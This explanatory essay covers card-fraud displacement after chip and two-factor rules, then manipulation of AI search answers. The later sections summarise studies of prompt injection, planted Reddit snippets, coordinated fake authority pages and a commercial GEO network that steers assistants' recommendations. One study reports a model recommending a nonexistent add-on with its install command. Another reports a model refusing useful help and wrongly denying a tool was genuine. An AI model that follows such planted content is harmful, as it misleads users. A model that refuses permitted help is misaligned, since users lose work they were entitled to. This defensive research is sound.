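The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data every time someone uses it. A criminal can read the data with a device hidden in the card slot of a cash machine and write it onto a blank card. A terminal that reads only stripes can't distinguish the copy from the original.

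A chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. For each payment, the terminal sends the chip the amount and some other details, and the chip uses the key to calculate a code valid only for that payment. The bank also has the key, so it can check the code. A criminal who records the exchange can't reuse the code or calculate the next one.

The chip is not used when someone shops online. The buyer types in the card number, expiry date and security code, which are all printed on the card. A fraudster who has these details can therefore commit card-not-present fraud however secure the chip is.

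Britain switched to chip cards and PINs in the mid-2000s. APACS, the UK payments association at the time, recorded £129.7 million of counterfeit card fraud and £150.8 million of card-not-present fraud in 2004. By 2008, these had risen to £169.8 million and £328.4 million. Counterfeiting continued at first because British cards still had magnetic stripes, which criminals could copy and use in countries without chip terminals. It has declined since 2008 as more countries adopted chips, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The table shows the report's figures for the past decade, in millions of pounds.

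| Type of card fraud | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | 36.9 | 4.7 | −32.2 |
| Card not present | 432.3 | 423.5 | −8.8 |
| Lost or stolen card | 96.3 | 109.8 | +13.5 |
| Identity theft | 40.0 | 54.0 | +14.0 |
| Card stolen in the post | 12.5 | 2.8 | −9.7 |
| Total | 618.1 | 594.9 | −23.2 |

Counterfeiting fell by 87%, and card-not-present losses ended slightly lower than they began. Some counterfeiters may have turned to stealing real cards, since a thief who also watches the owner type the PIN doesn't need a copy. But there are other reasons for the rise in lost and stolen card fraud. Banks have issued more cards, and contactless payments, which usually need no PIN, accounted for £46.8 million of fraud in 2025.

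The United States adopted chips later. From October 2015, its card networks made a shop liable for counterfeit fraud if the card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. US online retail sales also grew by about 15% that year. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $3.91 billion. The actual figure was $0.66 billion higher, which equals 86% of the $0.77 billion drop in in-person fraud.

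That 86% is a rough estimate from a single year, and it assumes in-person fraud would have stayed level without the chips. If in-person fraud would have risen by 5%, the displaced share falls to 69%. Under either assumption, much of the fraud probably moved.

### A second check on online payments

Strong customer authentication (SCA) prevents some of the fraud that chips don't. It requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. When she buys online, her bank might send a request to its app on her phone, which she approves with her fingerprint. A fraudster who has only her card details can't approve the request.

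For remote payments, the approval must also be specific to the amount and the payee, a requirement called *dynamic linking*. A fraudster who intercepts the code for an €80 purchase at a shoe shop can't use it to spend €800 on electronics.

EU law introduced the requirement in 2020. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the technical rules for SCA, publish figures on its effects. Card-not-present fraud fell by 12% in 2021 as the requirement came into use across the market, according to the ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*. The same data show a 37% fall in counterfeit fraud in 2020, but the pandemic kept people away from shops and foreign cash machines that year, so security doesn't account for all of that fall.

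The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) compares payments with and without strong customer authentication (SCA) in the European Economic Area (EEA). In 2024, card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

These ratios don't measure how SCA affects fraud in online purchases, because both groups mix shop payments with remote ones. Paying with a chip card and PIN counts as SCA, while most shop payments without SCA are contactless. Banks also choose when to apply SCA. For bank transfers, unlike card payments, the fraud rate is higher with SCA. Banks often exempt very safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, so the riskier ones remain in the SCA group.

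One exemption lets banks skip the second check on remote payments that their risk analysis rates as safe. Card payments under this exemption still had a fraud rate of about 0.08% in the second half of 2024, close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments that year. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters target payments likely to be exempt. Alternatively, fraudsters may attempt fraud on these payments no more often than on others but succeed more often because the second check is missing.

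Fraudsters can also look for shops in countries that don't require SCA. Card fraud rates were 17 times as high for payments to recipients outside the EEA as for domestic payments, and EBA (2025) notes that SCA is often not used there. Foreign payments may be riskier for other reasons, but one would expect fraudsters who were avoiding SCA to go there.

In Britain, online shops had to support strong customer authentication (SCA) from March 2022. Card-not-present losses fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes their banks send them. A criminal can use the code to make a single purchase or to register the stolen card in a digital wallet on their own phone.

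The second check required by strong customer authentication (SCA) still seems to limit how much a fraudster gets from each case. Card-not-present cases rose from 2.1 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss per case fell from £169 to £132. UK Finance credits SCA with lowering the average.

### Customers who send the money themselves

A criminal doesn't need the customer's passcode if he can trick her into sending the money herself. In this kind of fraud, called *authorised push payment fraud*, he might pose as her bank or advertise a fake investment. SCA can confirm that she is making the payment, but not that the recipient is honest.

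This kind of deception accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in the EEA in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, so fraud by deceiving the payer grew from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion. Other transfer fraud fell by only about €0.05 billion. Even if that whole fall came from criminals switching to deception, it would explain less than a tenth of the growth in deception.

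The newest British figures are consistent with this pattern. In the first half of 2026, losses to authorised fraud rose by 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses to unauthorised fraud, which includes card fraud, fell by 2% to £343.5 million.

Banks can prevent some of these scams more easily than others. If a criminal poses as a customer's solicitor and sends her new account details, the bank can warn her that the name on the account doesn't match. Losses from scams that redirect payments like this fell from about £160 million in 2024 to £139 million in 2025. A name check doesn't help if the customer means to pay the scammer because she believes in his investment scheme or wants the phone he claims to be selling. Losses from scams of this kind rose by 35% to £437 million, an increase more than five times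 the fall in losses from redirected payments.

The timing is uncertain, however. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and the victim of an investment scam may take years to realise what has happened. Many of the cases recorded in 2025 therefore began earlier.

Since October 2024, UK payment providers have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised fraud, and the sending and receiving providers share the cost. A bank that holds a scammer's account now has a direct financial reason to close it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent review published by the Payment Systems Regulator found that the UK's policies on these scams reduced fraud losses in their first year.

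The 19% rise in authorised fraud that UK Finance recorded for 2025 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its figures include payments outside the scheme, such as international transfers. Which?, a consumer group, says that authorised fraud rose especially in international transfers and in transfers between accounts at the same bank, neither of which the scheme covers. Displacement would produce this pattern, but people may also have been making more of these transfers.

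Scammers have also begun persuading victims to approve card payments instead of bank transfers, according to Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, said in June 2026 that complaints about scams that mix payment types were still rising. Complaints are only a rough guide to losses, because victims are more likely to complain when their bank refuses a refund.

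### Judging whether defenders keep pace

Total losses show how much criminals take, while a loss rate shows how risky it is to spend money. The two can move in different directions, so they need to cover the same years and the same payments. The ECB gives both halves of the calculation for cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area, which includes the EU and several neighbouring countries:

| | 2019 | 2021 |
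|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | €1.87 billion | €1.53 billion |
| Card spending | €5.16 trillion | €5.40 trillion |
| Fraud per €100 spent | 3.6 cents | 2.8 cents |

In 2019, fraud losses were €1.87 billion on €5.16 trillion of card transactions, or €0.036 per €100. Total losses fell by 18% and the loss rate by 22%, so defenders gained on both measures.

British card losses rose from £574.2 million in 2020 to £594.9 million in 2025, but the loss rate fell from 7.6p to 5.7p per £100 spent, which implies that card spending grew by about 38%. After adjusting for inflation, total losses were lower in 2025 than in 2020.

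The fraud rate can also fall when measured by value but rise when measured by number of payments. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the value of instant bank transfers in the euro area grew by 74% and the value of fraud on them by 59%, so a smaller share of the money was lost to fraud. Over the same period, the number of transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so a larger share of transfers was fraudulent.

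Changes in how officials collect data can look like changes in fraud. The ECB reported 2.8 cents of card fraud per €100 for 2021, and the EBA and ECB reported 3.3 cents for 2024. The first figure comes from card schemes and the second from banks and other payment providers, so the difference between them isn't a trend. The EBA and ECB also advise against comparing editions of their report, because later ones revise the data.

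Even a consistent loss rate leaves out some of the costs. Suppose customers spend £100 million by card and lose 6p per £100, or £60,000, to fraud. Their banks become stricter and cut fraud to £40,000, but also refuse £1 million of genuine purchases. The loss rate falls to about 4p per £100. If the customers give up on a fifth of the refused purchases and shops make a 10% profit on sales, the shops lose £20,000 of profit, as much as the banks saved. The rate also leaves out what banks and shops spend on security and the time customers spend on extra checks.

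Some losses never reach the statistics. Thirteen European countries reported no direct debit fraud for 2024, probably in part because customers can claim a refund within eight weeks without anyone checking whether the payment was fraudulent. Victims who are embarrassed or don't realise they have been cheated may not report the loss either.

A loss rate also doesn't show who bears the losses. In 2024, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in the EEA but about 85% of losses on bank transfers. The split for cards varied by country, with payment providers bearing more than 80% of the losses in Ireland and customers bearing most of them in Slovakia and Hungary. When fraud moves from cards to transfers, customers lose more even if the total stays the same. This shift also gives banks less financial reason to improve their security. In Britain, victims of authorised fraud got back 65% of their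 losses in the first half of 2026, while UK Finance says that banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud.

### Does fraud only move?

Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, told Which? that "fraud is like a balloon – squeeze it and it expands somewhere else." Taken literally, this means 100% of the fraud blocked on one route always moves to another.

Online shopping can make it look as though fraud has moved when only the customers have. Remote payments made up 22% of card spending in the EEA in the first half of 2022 and 28% in the second half of 2024. In 2024, they lost 9.1 cents per €100 to fraud, compared with 0.7 cents for other card payments. Applying these two rates to both periods gives the following overall loss per €100:

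early 2022: 0.22 × 9.1 + 0.78 × 0.7 = 2.5 cents

late 2024: 0.28 × 9.1 + 0.72 × 0.7 = 3.1 cents

The actual figures were 2.6 and 3.1 cents, so the growth of online shopping could explain almost all of the increase, even if fraudsters had not changed their behaviour. The match is partly luck, since the overall rate reached 3.4 cents in between. But remote payments accounted for 83% of card fraud at both the start and the end of the period, and that share would probably have risen if fraudsters had been moving online faster than shoppers.

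The British figures can be used to test whether fraud moved from cards to other kinds of payment. If card fraud had grown in line with card spending after 2020, it would have reached about £793 million in 2025, £198 million more than the actual figure. Authorised fraud rose by £156 million over the same period. If authorised fraud would otherwise have stayed flat, up to 79% of the £198 million could have moved to authorised payments. If it would have grown by 38% anyway, as card spending did, none of the £198 million moved there.

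Complete displacement is possible under other assumptions. For example, if card fraud would otherwise have grown by only 16% and authorised fraud by 20%, then card fraud was just over £71 million lower than expected and authorised fraud was higher by about the same amount. But authorised fraud also grows for reasons unrelated to card security, and the more of its growth they explain, the less can have come from cards. Two-thirds of British cases in 2025 began online, often with a seller or an advertisement on social media, and scammers would have found victims there even if banks had not made cards safer.

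These totals also can't show whether the same people are involved. Copying a magnetic stripe takes different skills from running a fake romance for months, so a gang shut out of one may not be able to switch to the other. Banks could learn more by tracing the accounts that receive stolen money. If accounts that once collected card fraud proceeds started receiving transfers from scam victims soon after a security change, that would be much better evidence of displacement than two national totals moving in opposite directions.

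## Manipulating answers written by language models

Search spam can move to a new channel too, because many people now ask a language model instead of reading a list of search results. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a report that over 700 million people in China had used generative AI by mid-2026, and that about three-quarters of them said they used it to answer questions. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means changing web content so that language models cite or recommend it in their answers. Like SEO, it includes both honest and dishonest work.

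### From question to answer

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten assistants that search the web and found that they work in three stages. First, the model decides whether it needs to search and usually writes its own queries. Next, a search engine fetches pages for those queries, and a re-ranking step keeps the most relevant ones. Finally, the model reads the remaining pages, chooses its sources and writes the answer. For many pages, it reads only the title and the *snippet*, the short summary that search engines show under each result.

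A manipulated page can drop out at retrieval, at re-ranking, or when the model writes its answer. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces one attack from another team's experiment through these stages. The attack succeeded at retrieval in 91% of trials, survived re-ranking in 62.5%, and affected the final answer in 48%. A study that looked only at the pages left after re-ranking would report a 77% success rate for the same attack.

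Pages also compete with each other for selection. In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026), who works for an AI company, trained a small model to rewrite snippets so that a language model would choose them as sources. The training worked only when the rewriter was given the competing snippets as well as its own. Smirnov also changed other parts of the training, so the improvement may have had other causes. But it makes sense that a snippet has to look better than its competitors to be chosen.

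### Clear writing, promotion, false claims and hidden instructions

Suppose a company that sells standing desks wants assistants to recommend them. It could rewrite its product page to make the price and dimensions easy to find, which is improvement in the sense used earlier. It could publish a list of the ten best desks with its own at the top, which is biased promotion even if every fact in the list is correct. It could invent a clinical trial in which its desks cured back pain. Or it could hide an instruction in the page's code for any language model reading it to recommend the desk, a method researchers call *prompt injection*.

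A fact-checker could catch the invented trial, and a filter could look for hidden commands. The list is harder to deal with because it contains neither lies nor commands. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on the standard. Tang and colleagues follow Chinese law, which requires advertising to be identifiable, so they treat an unlabelled paid article as covert advertising even if it is accurate.

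### Old spam rarely gets through

Chen, Hong and colleagues tested whether older forms of search spam work on assistants. They collected 1,000 real spam pages from Google's top 50 results, 200 for each of five techniques, including cloaking, keyword stuffing and link farms. They then put the matching queries to nine assistants three times each, for a total of 27,000 requests, and counted an attack as successful if the spam page appeared among the answer's references.

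The assistants blocked 99.78% of the attacks. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 1,570 would fail because the assistant didn't search, and about 8,280 because the search didn't return the spam page. In the remaining 150 or so, the search would return the page, but the assistants would leave it out of their references in about 130 cases. The other 22 attempts would succeed.

This overstates how well assistants recognise spam. The researchers chose pages that had already succeeded on Google, often far down the results. An assistant that used another search engine, or read only the first few results, would miss many of them without detecting anything. ChatGPT did not search in 75.8% of cases, which counts as blocking the spam but may leave the user without an up-to-date answer. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

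Spammers can adapt as well. The researchers built 450 websites and tried seven strategies designed for assistants. Two of them, tailoring pages to the queries that assistants write and breaking the text into segments, doubled the rate of successful manipulation compared with the baseline.

### What models will endorse

A model may ignore a manipulated page even after it has been retrieved. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often 13 models recommended the attacker's product. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with fabricated ones, without publishing anything on the live web. The table shows how often each method worked, averaged over the models.

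| Manipulation | Success |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the model | 0.3% |
| Snippet that makes a claim missing from the page | 1.2% |
| Hidden text that poses as evidence | 2.4% |
| One page that poses as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions hardly ever worked, probably because developers train models to recognise and refuse them. False evidence worked much better. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one of the three agreeing pages, 55% with two and 77% with all three. Repeating the same authority page two or three times made almost no difference. The model apparently discounted copies but treated different-looking pages as independent sources, even though one attacker had written them all.

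The choice of model mattered most. The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4 mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's answers often included a note that the planted pages might be coordinated. GPT-5.4 mini searched very little and seems to have relied on its training data, which protects it from false pages but could also make it miss new pages that are accurate.

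When the most elaborate attack failed to get the product recommended, 15% of the answers still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

A prompt telling the model to check its sources reduced the attacks' success rate in all three models the researchers tried it on. The rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Running the models inside OpenClaw, a popular framework for AI agents, made two of them harder to manipulate but made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to believe false authorities. Defences therefore need to be tested on each model separately.

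All these rates apply only once the attacker's pages are in the top three results, and getting them there is often the hardest part. The rates also depend on grades from GPT-5.4 mini, which was one of the models tested, though its grades matched those of another company's model perfectly on a sample.

### Comments that reach research agents

An attacker without a high-ranking page can write on someone else's. *Deep-research agents* are programs that run many searches on a question and write a long report with references. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The agents retrieved the same few pages repeatedly.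 For example, one retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

The researchers then intercepted the search results on their way to the agents and added about 13 words to the snippet of one such page. In one case, the snippet came from a Reddit discussion of food in Austin, Texas, and the added sentence recommended a Mexican restaurant that didn't exist. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited Reddit.

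For Co-STORM, the agent that took in snippets most readily, the search returned the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the invented product or business in 50.6% of those, so the attack succeeded in 0.606 × 0.506 = 30.7% of all runs. Across the three agents, 38% to 51% of reports named the invented product or business when the agent had received the altered snippet. The range was 30% to 53% even when the agents received whole discussions, in which the planted text was at most 4% of the words.

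Success also depended on the topic. An invented roadside assistance company was easy to promote, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of the reports by agents that had encountered it. For weight-loss supplements, the agents rarely retrieved the same user-written page twice, so an attacker would have had few good pages to target.

A real attacker would probably do somewhat worse at getting retrieved. Zhang and colleagues chose each target based on which pages the agent had already retrieved for the same questions, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. But Zhang and colleagues also always put their text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

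The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without planting false information on the live web, so they compared the references in the agents' reports instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the references in Gemini Deep Research's reports but 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's. This suggests that OpenAI's agent was much less exposed to this kind of manipulation, although an agent can use a page without citing it.

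After an early version of the paper came out, the moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements realised that the community was under attack and changed their rules. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through one agent with a planted snippet, and about 10% of the agent's reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

The planted text can be even less conspicuous. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) rewrote one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles to mention an invented brand, without praising it or telling anyone to buy it. For questions closely related to the article, the search retrieved the altered passage up to 82.2% of the time, and up to 62.7% of answers named the brand. These are the best results from several settings, and they come from a small collection in which each article had little competition,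 whereas thousands of pages on the open web might answer the same question. Still, a filter would have little to detect, since the sentence makes no false claim and gives no instruction.

### A working GEO network

These experiments can't show whether anyone does this for a living. To find out, Tang and colleagues paid a Chinese GEO company to publish two articles about a fictitious firm. They noted which accounts posted the articles, searched for the other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process. They accepted an account only if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients or sharing titles with other accounts.

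The study covered 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms. These accounts had published an estimated 466,357 paid articles. The estimate is uncertain because software labelled most of the articles. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample of 153, but many would have matched by chance.

Nearly all the niche clients' articles promoted ordinary goods and services, such as skincare and exam preparation. Hardly anyone followed the accounts, and the median one on Bilibili, a video platform that also carries articles, had nine followers. Many of the accounts looked like news outlets or experts. Between 2024 and 2025, as Chinese assistants added web search, the share of lists and buying recommendations on the main Bilibili accounts rose from 16% to 57%. A typical article is about which brand of liver tablets is best, and ranks the client first.

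The researchers also put ten buyers' questions to nine assistants. For nine of the questions, network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting copies on other sites raised this to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the client raised it to 20%, though some of those pages were genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share on the strictest count, at 18%. It often cites Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform.

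In a second set of 14 questions, 52% of answers mentioned the network's client and 68% mentioned a leading brand in the same category. With so few questions, that gap could be due to chance. Clients who had bought more articles weren't mentioned more often. In the first set, 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning the client also mentioned the client themselves, compared with 15% of the other answers.

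None of this proves that the articles caused the recommendations, because a good brand might have both genuine coverage and a marketing budget. A fictitious product avoids this problem because it has no other coverage. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. This is a single demonstration, but it is better evidence of causation than the comparison of real brands.

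The network seems to have adapted after it attracted attention. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its example. Among 135 accounts active before and after it, the share of articles with ranking titles fell from 54% to 40%, and titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common in the network. One bicycle brand's campaign kept publishing rankings until September 2026, then changed within days. Of its next 80 articles, 71 took other forms, including articles that described existing rankings as misleading and promised the brand's "real" standing. The change coincided with a bulletin from a Chinese regulator's campaign against GEO marketing. This looks like adversarial adaptation, but the researchers can't rule out that the client simply ordered something different.

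### Why some tests find almost no effect

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2025) tested permitted GEO methods, such as making a text more fluent or authoritative or adding statistics and quotations. It used more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including shopping, news and debates. For each query, a model received several relevant documents and wrote an answer with references. A method succeeded if the model cited the altered document earlier than it had cited the original.

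Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and area gave a significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method moved a shop's product description up by an average of 0.36 places, while putting the description first among the documents the model received moved it up by 2.77. Ordinary SEO therefore still matters, because a search engine's ranking can influence the order in which a model reads its sources.

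The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same method, just as bought links stop helping when every competitor buys them.

The 2024 paper that introduced GEO had reported much better results for many of these methods, but it mainly measured how much of the answer was about each page. A model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier, so both results can be right. The studies in this section differ in other ways too:

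| Test | Where the page started | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old search spam | In Google's top 50 | The answer links to it | 0.22% |
| Fabricated pages | In the top three results | The answer recommends the product | 0% to 31.4%, depending on the model |
| Words added to a popular page | Wherever the search engine put it | The report names the product | 30.7% for one agent |
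| One brand mention | In a collection of 1,000 articles | The answer names the brand | Up to 62.7% |
| Better style | Already in front of the model | The answer cites it earlier | 3 of 54 combinations |

Qian and colleagues warn against ranking rates from such different designs. The rates depend heavily on the starting point. An invented brand never appears in the answer unless someone plants it, so every mention counts as a success. A real product description that the model would have cited anyway has much less room to improve. The tests also differ in what they give the model, since restyling a page adds no new facts, while a planted page adds what looks like new evidence. The results suggest that polishing a page's style has little effect, while adding a claim to pages the model already reads can have a large one.

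### How defenders have responded

By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. He cited the Cornell Tech study of research agents by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that Google would struggle to enforce this rule at the source.

Google can demote a website that breaks its policies, but demoting a Reddit discussion because someone planted a sentence in it also hides the honest advice there. Zhang and colleagues found that removing all user-written pages stopped their attack but made the reports worse, and that simple filters for unusual text didn't reliably find the planted words. A paid recommendation of 13 words can look exactly like a sincere one, so moderators, who can see an account's history, may be better able to act than Google.

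A similar problem arises when a company or its agent publishes a list that ranks the company's product first. By the broadest count, 86% of the pages that Tang and colleagues linked to the network had list-style titles, but so did 49% of the other pages that assistants cited. An assistant that ignored every page with such a title would therefore lose about half of its other sources. A model can discount the ranking if the list is on the company's own website, but it has no such warning when the same list appears under the name of what looks like a news outlet.

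Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordination between accounts, because it persisted when the network changed its titles. An assistant could treat ten articles from linked accounts as one source, which would also weaken the false consensus that worked so well in the experiments. This would harm some innocent accounts, though less than a ban would. The researchers' rule for identifying network accounts was correct about 92% of the time in a small sample from Bilibili. If that held for all 2,397 accounts it flagged there, about 185 would be innocent.

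### When weaker attacks make restraint harder

Competing companies may have an incentive to manipulate answers even though they all lose if manipulation makes the answers useless. Nestaas et al. (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, demonstrated attacks on the live search assistants of Bing and Perplexity and argued that such attacks can create a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by attacking, regardless of what the others do, but all of them are worse off if everyone attacks.

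Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, asks when two companies that meet again and again would refrain. In every period they share a market worth 1. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that company takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get so bad that the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value. Each company refrains until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Let δ be the value today of one euro earned in the next period, so a patient company has a δ close to 1. Both companies can keep refraining if

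δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²).

A defence that lowers p, an attack's chance of success, can unexpectedly make restraint harder. Suppose the market is worth €100 a period and shrinks to €20 if both attacks succeed. An attack with a 90% chance of success costs €9, and one with a 30% chance costs €3.

| | 90% success | 30% success |
|---|---|---|
| Each earns if both refrain | €50 | €50 |
| Expected profit from attacking alone | €86 | €62 |
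| Expected profit if both attack | €8.60 | €43.40 |
| Smallest δ that sustains restraint | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The better defence cuts the immediate gain from attacking from €36 to €12. But it cuts the later loss even more, from €41.40 a period to €6.60, because repeated weak attacks do little damage. If δ is 0.55, the companies can sustain restraint when attacks are strong but not when they are weak. The defence could then make things worse for users, who would go from no attacks to two per period, with at least one succeeding in 51% of periods.

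The result depends on what attacks cost. If every attack cost €10 regardless of its chance of success, the same defence would lower the smallest δ from 0.45 to 0.27 and make restraint easier. Raising the cost of attacks always helps in this model.

A limit on the success rate can also be useless. Suppose an attack costs €10 times the square of its success rate, and δ is 0.5. A company then does best with an attack that works about 42% of the time, so a defence that caps the success rate at 60% changes nothing. Hu calls this a "futile defense region".

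The model is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. It assumes that each company sees when the other attacks, while the GEO network's clients hide behind accounts that look independent. Hu notes that imperfect information would make it even harder for companies to refrain from attacking. In a market with hundreds of companies, they may never have refrained at all. In that case, a defence that makes attacks fail more often simply protects users.

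### A reader that can be persuaded

A person who sees ten search results can notice that one is an advertisement or that a website looks poorly made. An AI assistant merges several pages into one answer, and the user may never open the references. A writer with few followers can therefore reach people who would not otherwise have found the article. Being one of the few pages used in an answer also becomes more valuable, and language models make the articles cheaper to write.

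Several pages that repeat a claim in different words take little effort to produce, yet they can look like independent evidence. For the bicycle brand, the network spread a story about a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among manufacturers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated it in two of three answers. Checking the answers against their references wouldn't have helped, because the references contained the same claim. But Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. A model can also be harder to mislead than many human readers, and it can compare dozens of pages in seconds.

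Persuading a model is more dangerous when its advice leads directly to an action. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models which add-on to install in OpenClaw for ten sensitive tasks, after planting three pages that agreed with each other about an add-on that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini recommended it every time and gave the exact command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, but it also gave no useful answer for any of the ten tasks when there were no planted pages. In eight of those cases, it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine.

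## What search spam and card fraud show about keeping learned systems reliable

The history of search and card payments suggests a hopeful argument about learned systems in general:

1. Search engines and card issuers have faced motivated adversaries for decades.
2. People can still use both.
3. Defenders have managed this by monitoring and repairing their systems, not by building models that nobody can fool.
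4. Defenders of other learned systems can therefore keep them reliable in the same way.

This would be good news, because nobody knows how to build a model that can't be fooled. The first three statements are roughly true, but the conclusion follows only for some systems.

### How strong the record is

Spammers and fraudsters mostly want money, and they usually choose cheap methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with the attackers in most research. Researchers typically use a model's gradients, which show how each part of an input affects the output, to calculate a small change that will mislead the model. Real attackers seem to guess or follow rough rules of thumb. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, explained that the main expense in an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing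 obvious in common, not doing the calculation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise notes that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector.

The record therefore mostly shows that defenders can tolerate simple attacks by people who stop when the attacks become unprofitable. A government that wanted to disrupt a rival's card payments wouldn't stop because its attacks lost money. Attackers may also prefer simple methods only because those still work, and could switch to better ones if defenders blocked the simple ones.

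On average, people can still use both systems. British card fraud cost only 5.7p per £100 spent in 2025. But in the worst-hit markets for counterfeit goods, spam at times made up between 31% and 42% of the top 100 search results. Choosing search and card payments as examples also creates a selection effect, since they are famous partly because they survived. Search engines gave up on the keywords meta tag after spammers ruined it, and a study of failed signals and failed websites would be less encouraging.

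Some of the most effective defences go beyond monitoring and repair. Counterfeit card fraud in Britain has almost disappeared, mainly because chips give the bank a code to check, which leaves no learned model to fool. Refunds also help, because they keep people using their cards even though some fraud succeeds. By comparison, daily retraining on late labels alone helped little in one of the datasets that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used. Apruzzese and colleagues emphasise that a model is only one component of a larger system. Search engines and banks have kept fallible models useful by combining them with other checks, human reviewers and rules about who pays for mistakes.

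### When repair is enough

Repair works best under four conditions, which card payments meet better than most systems. The table compares card payments with search and with bank transfers that scammers trick people into making.

| Condition | Card payments | Search results | Transfers to scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single error is small | Usually, because cards have limits | Usually | Often not; a victim can lose her savings |
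| The defender can reverse the loss | The bank can refund the customer | Google can demote the page, but can't return a visitor's money | Often not, once the scammer has moved the money |
| Failures become visible | Yes, but often weeks later | Sometimes | Some victims take years to realise |
| The defender can change the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the customer herself approves the payment |

A refund moves the loss from the cardholder to the bank or shop, which can absorb it and has a reason to improve the system.

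Transfers are a useful comparison with cards because the same banks handle both, often with similar models. In 2024, customers in the European Economic Area bore a much larger share of the losses from transfers than from cards, partly because refund laws differ, and transfer fraud grew quickly. Experience with card fraud has not been enough to make transfers equally safe.

Other learned systems also differ in which conditions they meet. A music recommender meets all four, since a bad song wastes a few minutes at most and the listener can skip it. A program that screens job applications doesn't meet the visibility condition, because the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. A program that controls valves in a chemical plant doesn't meet the conditions on the size and reversibility of errors, even if every failure is obvious.

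*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows mathematically how well repair can work when the conditions hold. In its model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes an attacker might take, and each unit spent on a route makes that route more expensive to use. The attacker sees this division and then picks a route. The defender knows only about routes already attacked, and after each attack moves some of the budget to the route used.

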